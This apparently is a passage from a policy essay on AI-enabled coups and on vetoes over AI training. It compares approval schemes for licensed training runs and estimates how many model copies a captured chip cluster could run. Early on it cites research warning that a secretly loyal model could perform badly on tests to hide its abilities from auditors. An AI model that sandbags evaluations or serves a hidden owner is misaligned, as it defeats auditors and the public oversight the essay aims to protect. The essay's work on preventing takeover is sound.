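The bodies might use AI to read applications, too. If all four relied on one company's model and that model had a secret loyalty, its owner could influence all four votes. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, and the same rule makes sense here. They also warn that a secretly loyal model could do badly on tests to hide its abilities. An auditor who looked only at test scores would then certify it in good faith, so auditors also need access to the training data and code.

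Automation could instead make coups harder, if AI systems reliably refused illegal orders that a frightened conscript would obey. The paper recommends rules requiring this, but adds that it may be hard to specify what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, as happens in a self-coup. The scenarios also depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper came out, but a law that will govern training for decades has to allow for such AI.

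Davidson and his coauthors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They respond that some safeguards need more than one person's consent to remove, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. Dividing the veto among several bodies could help in both respects, unless one election gives the same party control of them all.

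### Once a capable model exists

A veto on training can block new models but doesn't restrict the use of existing ones. Suppose a president gains control of the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and the 10,000 chips that trained it. Those chips perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11, so the cluster could produce about 20 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even a tenth as many copies could do the work of a large staff, and running them wouldn't require a training license.

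The president could also teach the model new skills with a small amount of fine-tuning, which would usually fall below the threshold. If the model can already help with a takeover, the veto comes too late to prevent that use.

A rule that treats silence as refusal could even help the takeover. A leader who already has the best model benefits when nobody else can train a better one. Closing parliament would then stop every rival from doing so, and the leader could describe this as respect for the law. Forethought's paper treats this kind of exclusive access as a danger in itself and recommends that several independent groups share the strongest capabilities. Refusing by default works against that recommendation once the leader attempting the takeover has the best model.

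The veto still has some value at this stage if the leader's model isn't good enough yet. Models have improved quickly, and a government limited to last year's model might lose its advantage to foreign competitors or find its systems vulnerable. But the law would also have to cover use. O'Keefe's proposed requirement for government deployments, with a separate statute for each sensitive use, would apply to a finished model. License hardware could in principle limit how many copies a government runs.

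### Testing two schemes against an attack

Suppose a president controls the agency and wants to approve an ally's dangerous training run and refuse a rival's good one. The other bodies are honest, but each approves 10% of dangerous runs and refuses 10% of good ones. One scheme requires approval from any two of the agency, the court and the legislature. The other adds an auditor and requires approval from any three of the four.

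| Situation | Two of three: ally's dangerous run approved | Two of three: rival's good run refused | Three of four: ally's dangerous run approved | Three of four: rival's good run refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President controls only the agency | 19% | 19% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Parliament also closed, silence is refusal | 10% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Parliament also closed, silence is approval | 100% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
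| President controls the agency and the court | 100% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

If silence counts as refusal, closing parliament makes it harder for the president to get the ally's run approved, because there is one fewer body that might approve it by mistake. Both schemes easily prevent that approval but completely fail to protect the rival. If silence counts as approval, the two-of-three scheme fails as soon as soldiers lock parliament's doors, since the agency's vote and the empty chamber's presumed approval are enough. This would happen even if the law let only one silent body count as approving. The law should therefore never count a body's silence as approval when someone has prevented it from meeting.

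Slow capture is worse, because a president who controls both the agency and the court decides everything under a two-of-three rule. Under a three-of-four rule, the president can block any rival's run but can't approve the ally's without another body's vote, just like a party that holds the agency and the legislature. Even a three-of-five rule would only partly withstand the capture of two bodies, since it would still have a 27.1% chance of wrongly approving the ally's run and the same chance of wrongly refusing a rival's. Few countries could find five bodies that one party couldn't win together.

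The 10% error rate is also too low for a self-coup. A judge who has just watched the president dismiss 13 colleagues may not examine an application calmly, and an auditor may fear for the office's budget. Their mistakes would tend to go in the same direction. The figures are more useful for comparing the two schemes than for predicting how well either would work.

A narrow rule could reduce the damage if a president suddenly closed the legislature. If force prevented the legislature from meeting, licenses it had already approved for private developers would continue until the runs ended, but no run by or for the government could start or continue. This would deny the president new models without stopping every rival. The court would have to declare that the legislature couldn't meet, as Guatemala's judges in effect did in 1993, and chips could then apply the rule without waiting for the army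 to choose a side. The rule could work against a president in the position of Fujimori in the first week of his self-coup, but not against one who, like Bukele, had already packed the court, because the court would never make the declaration.
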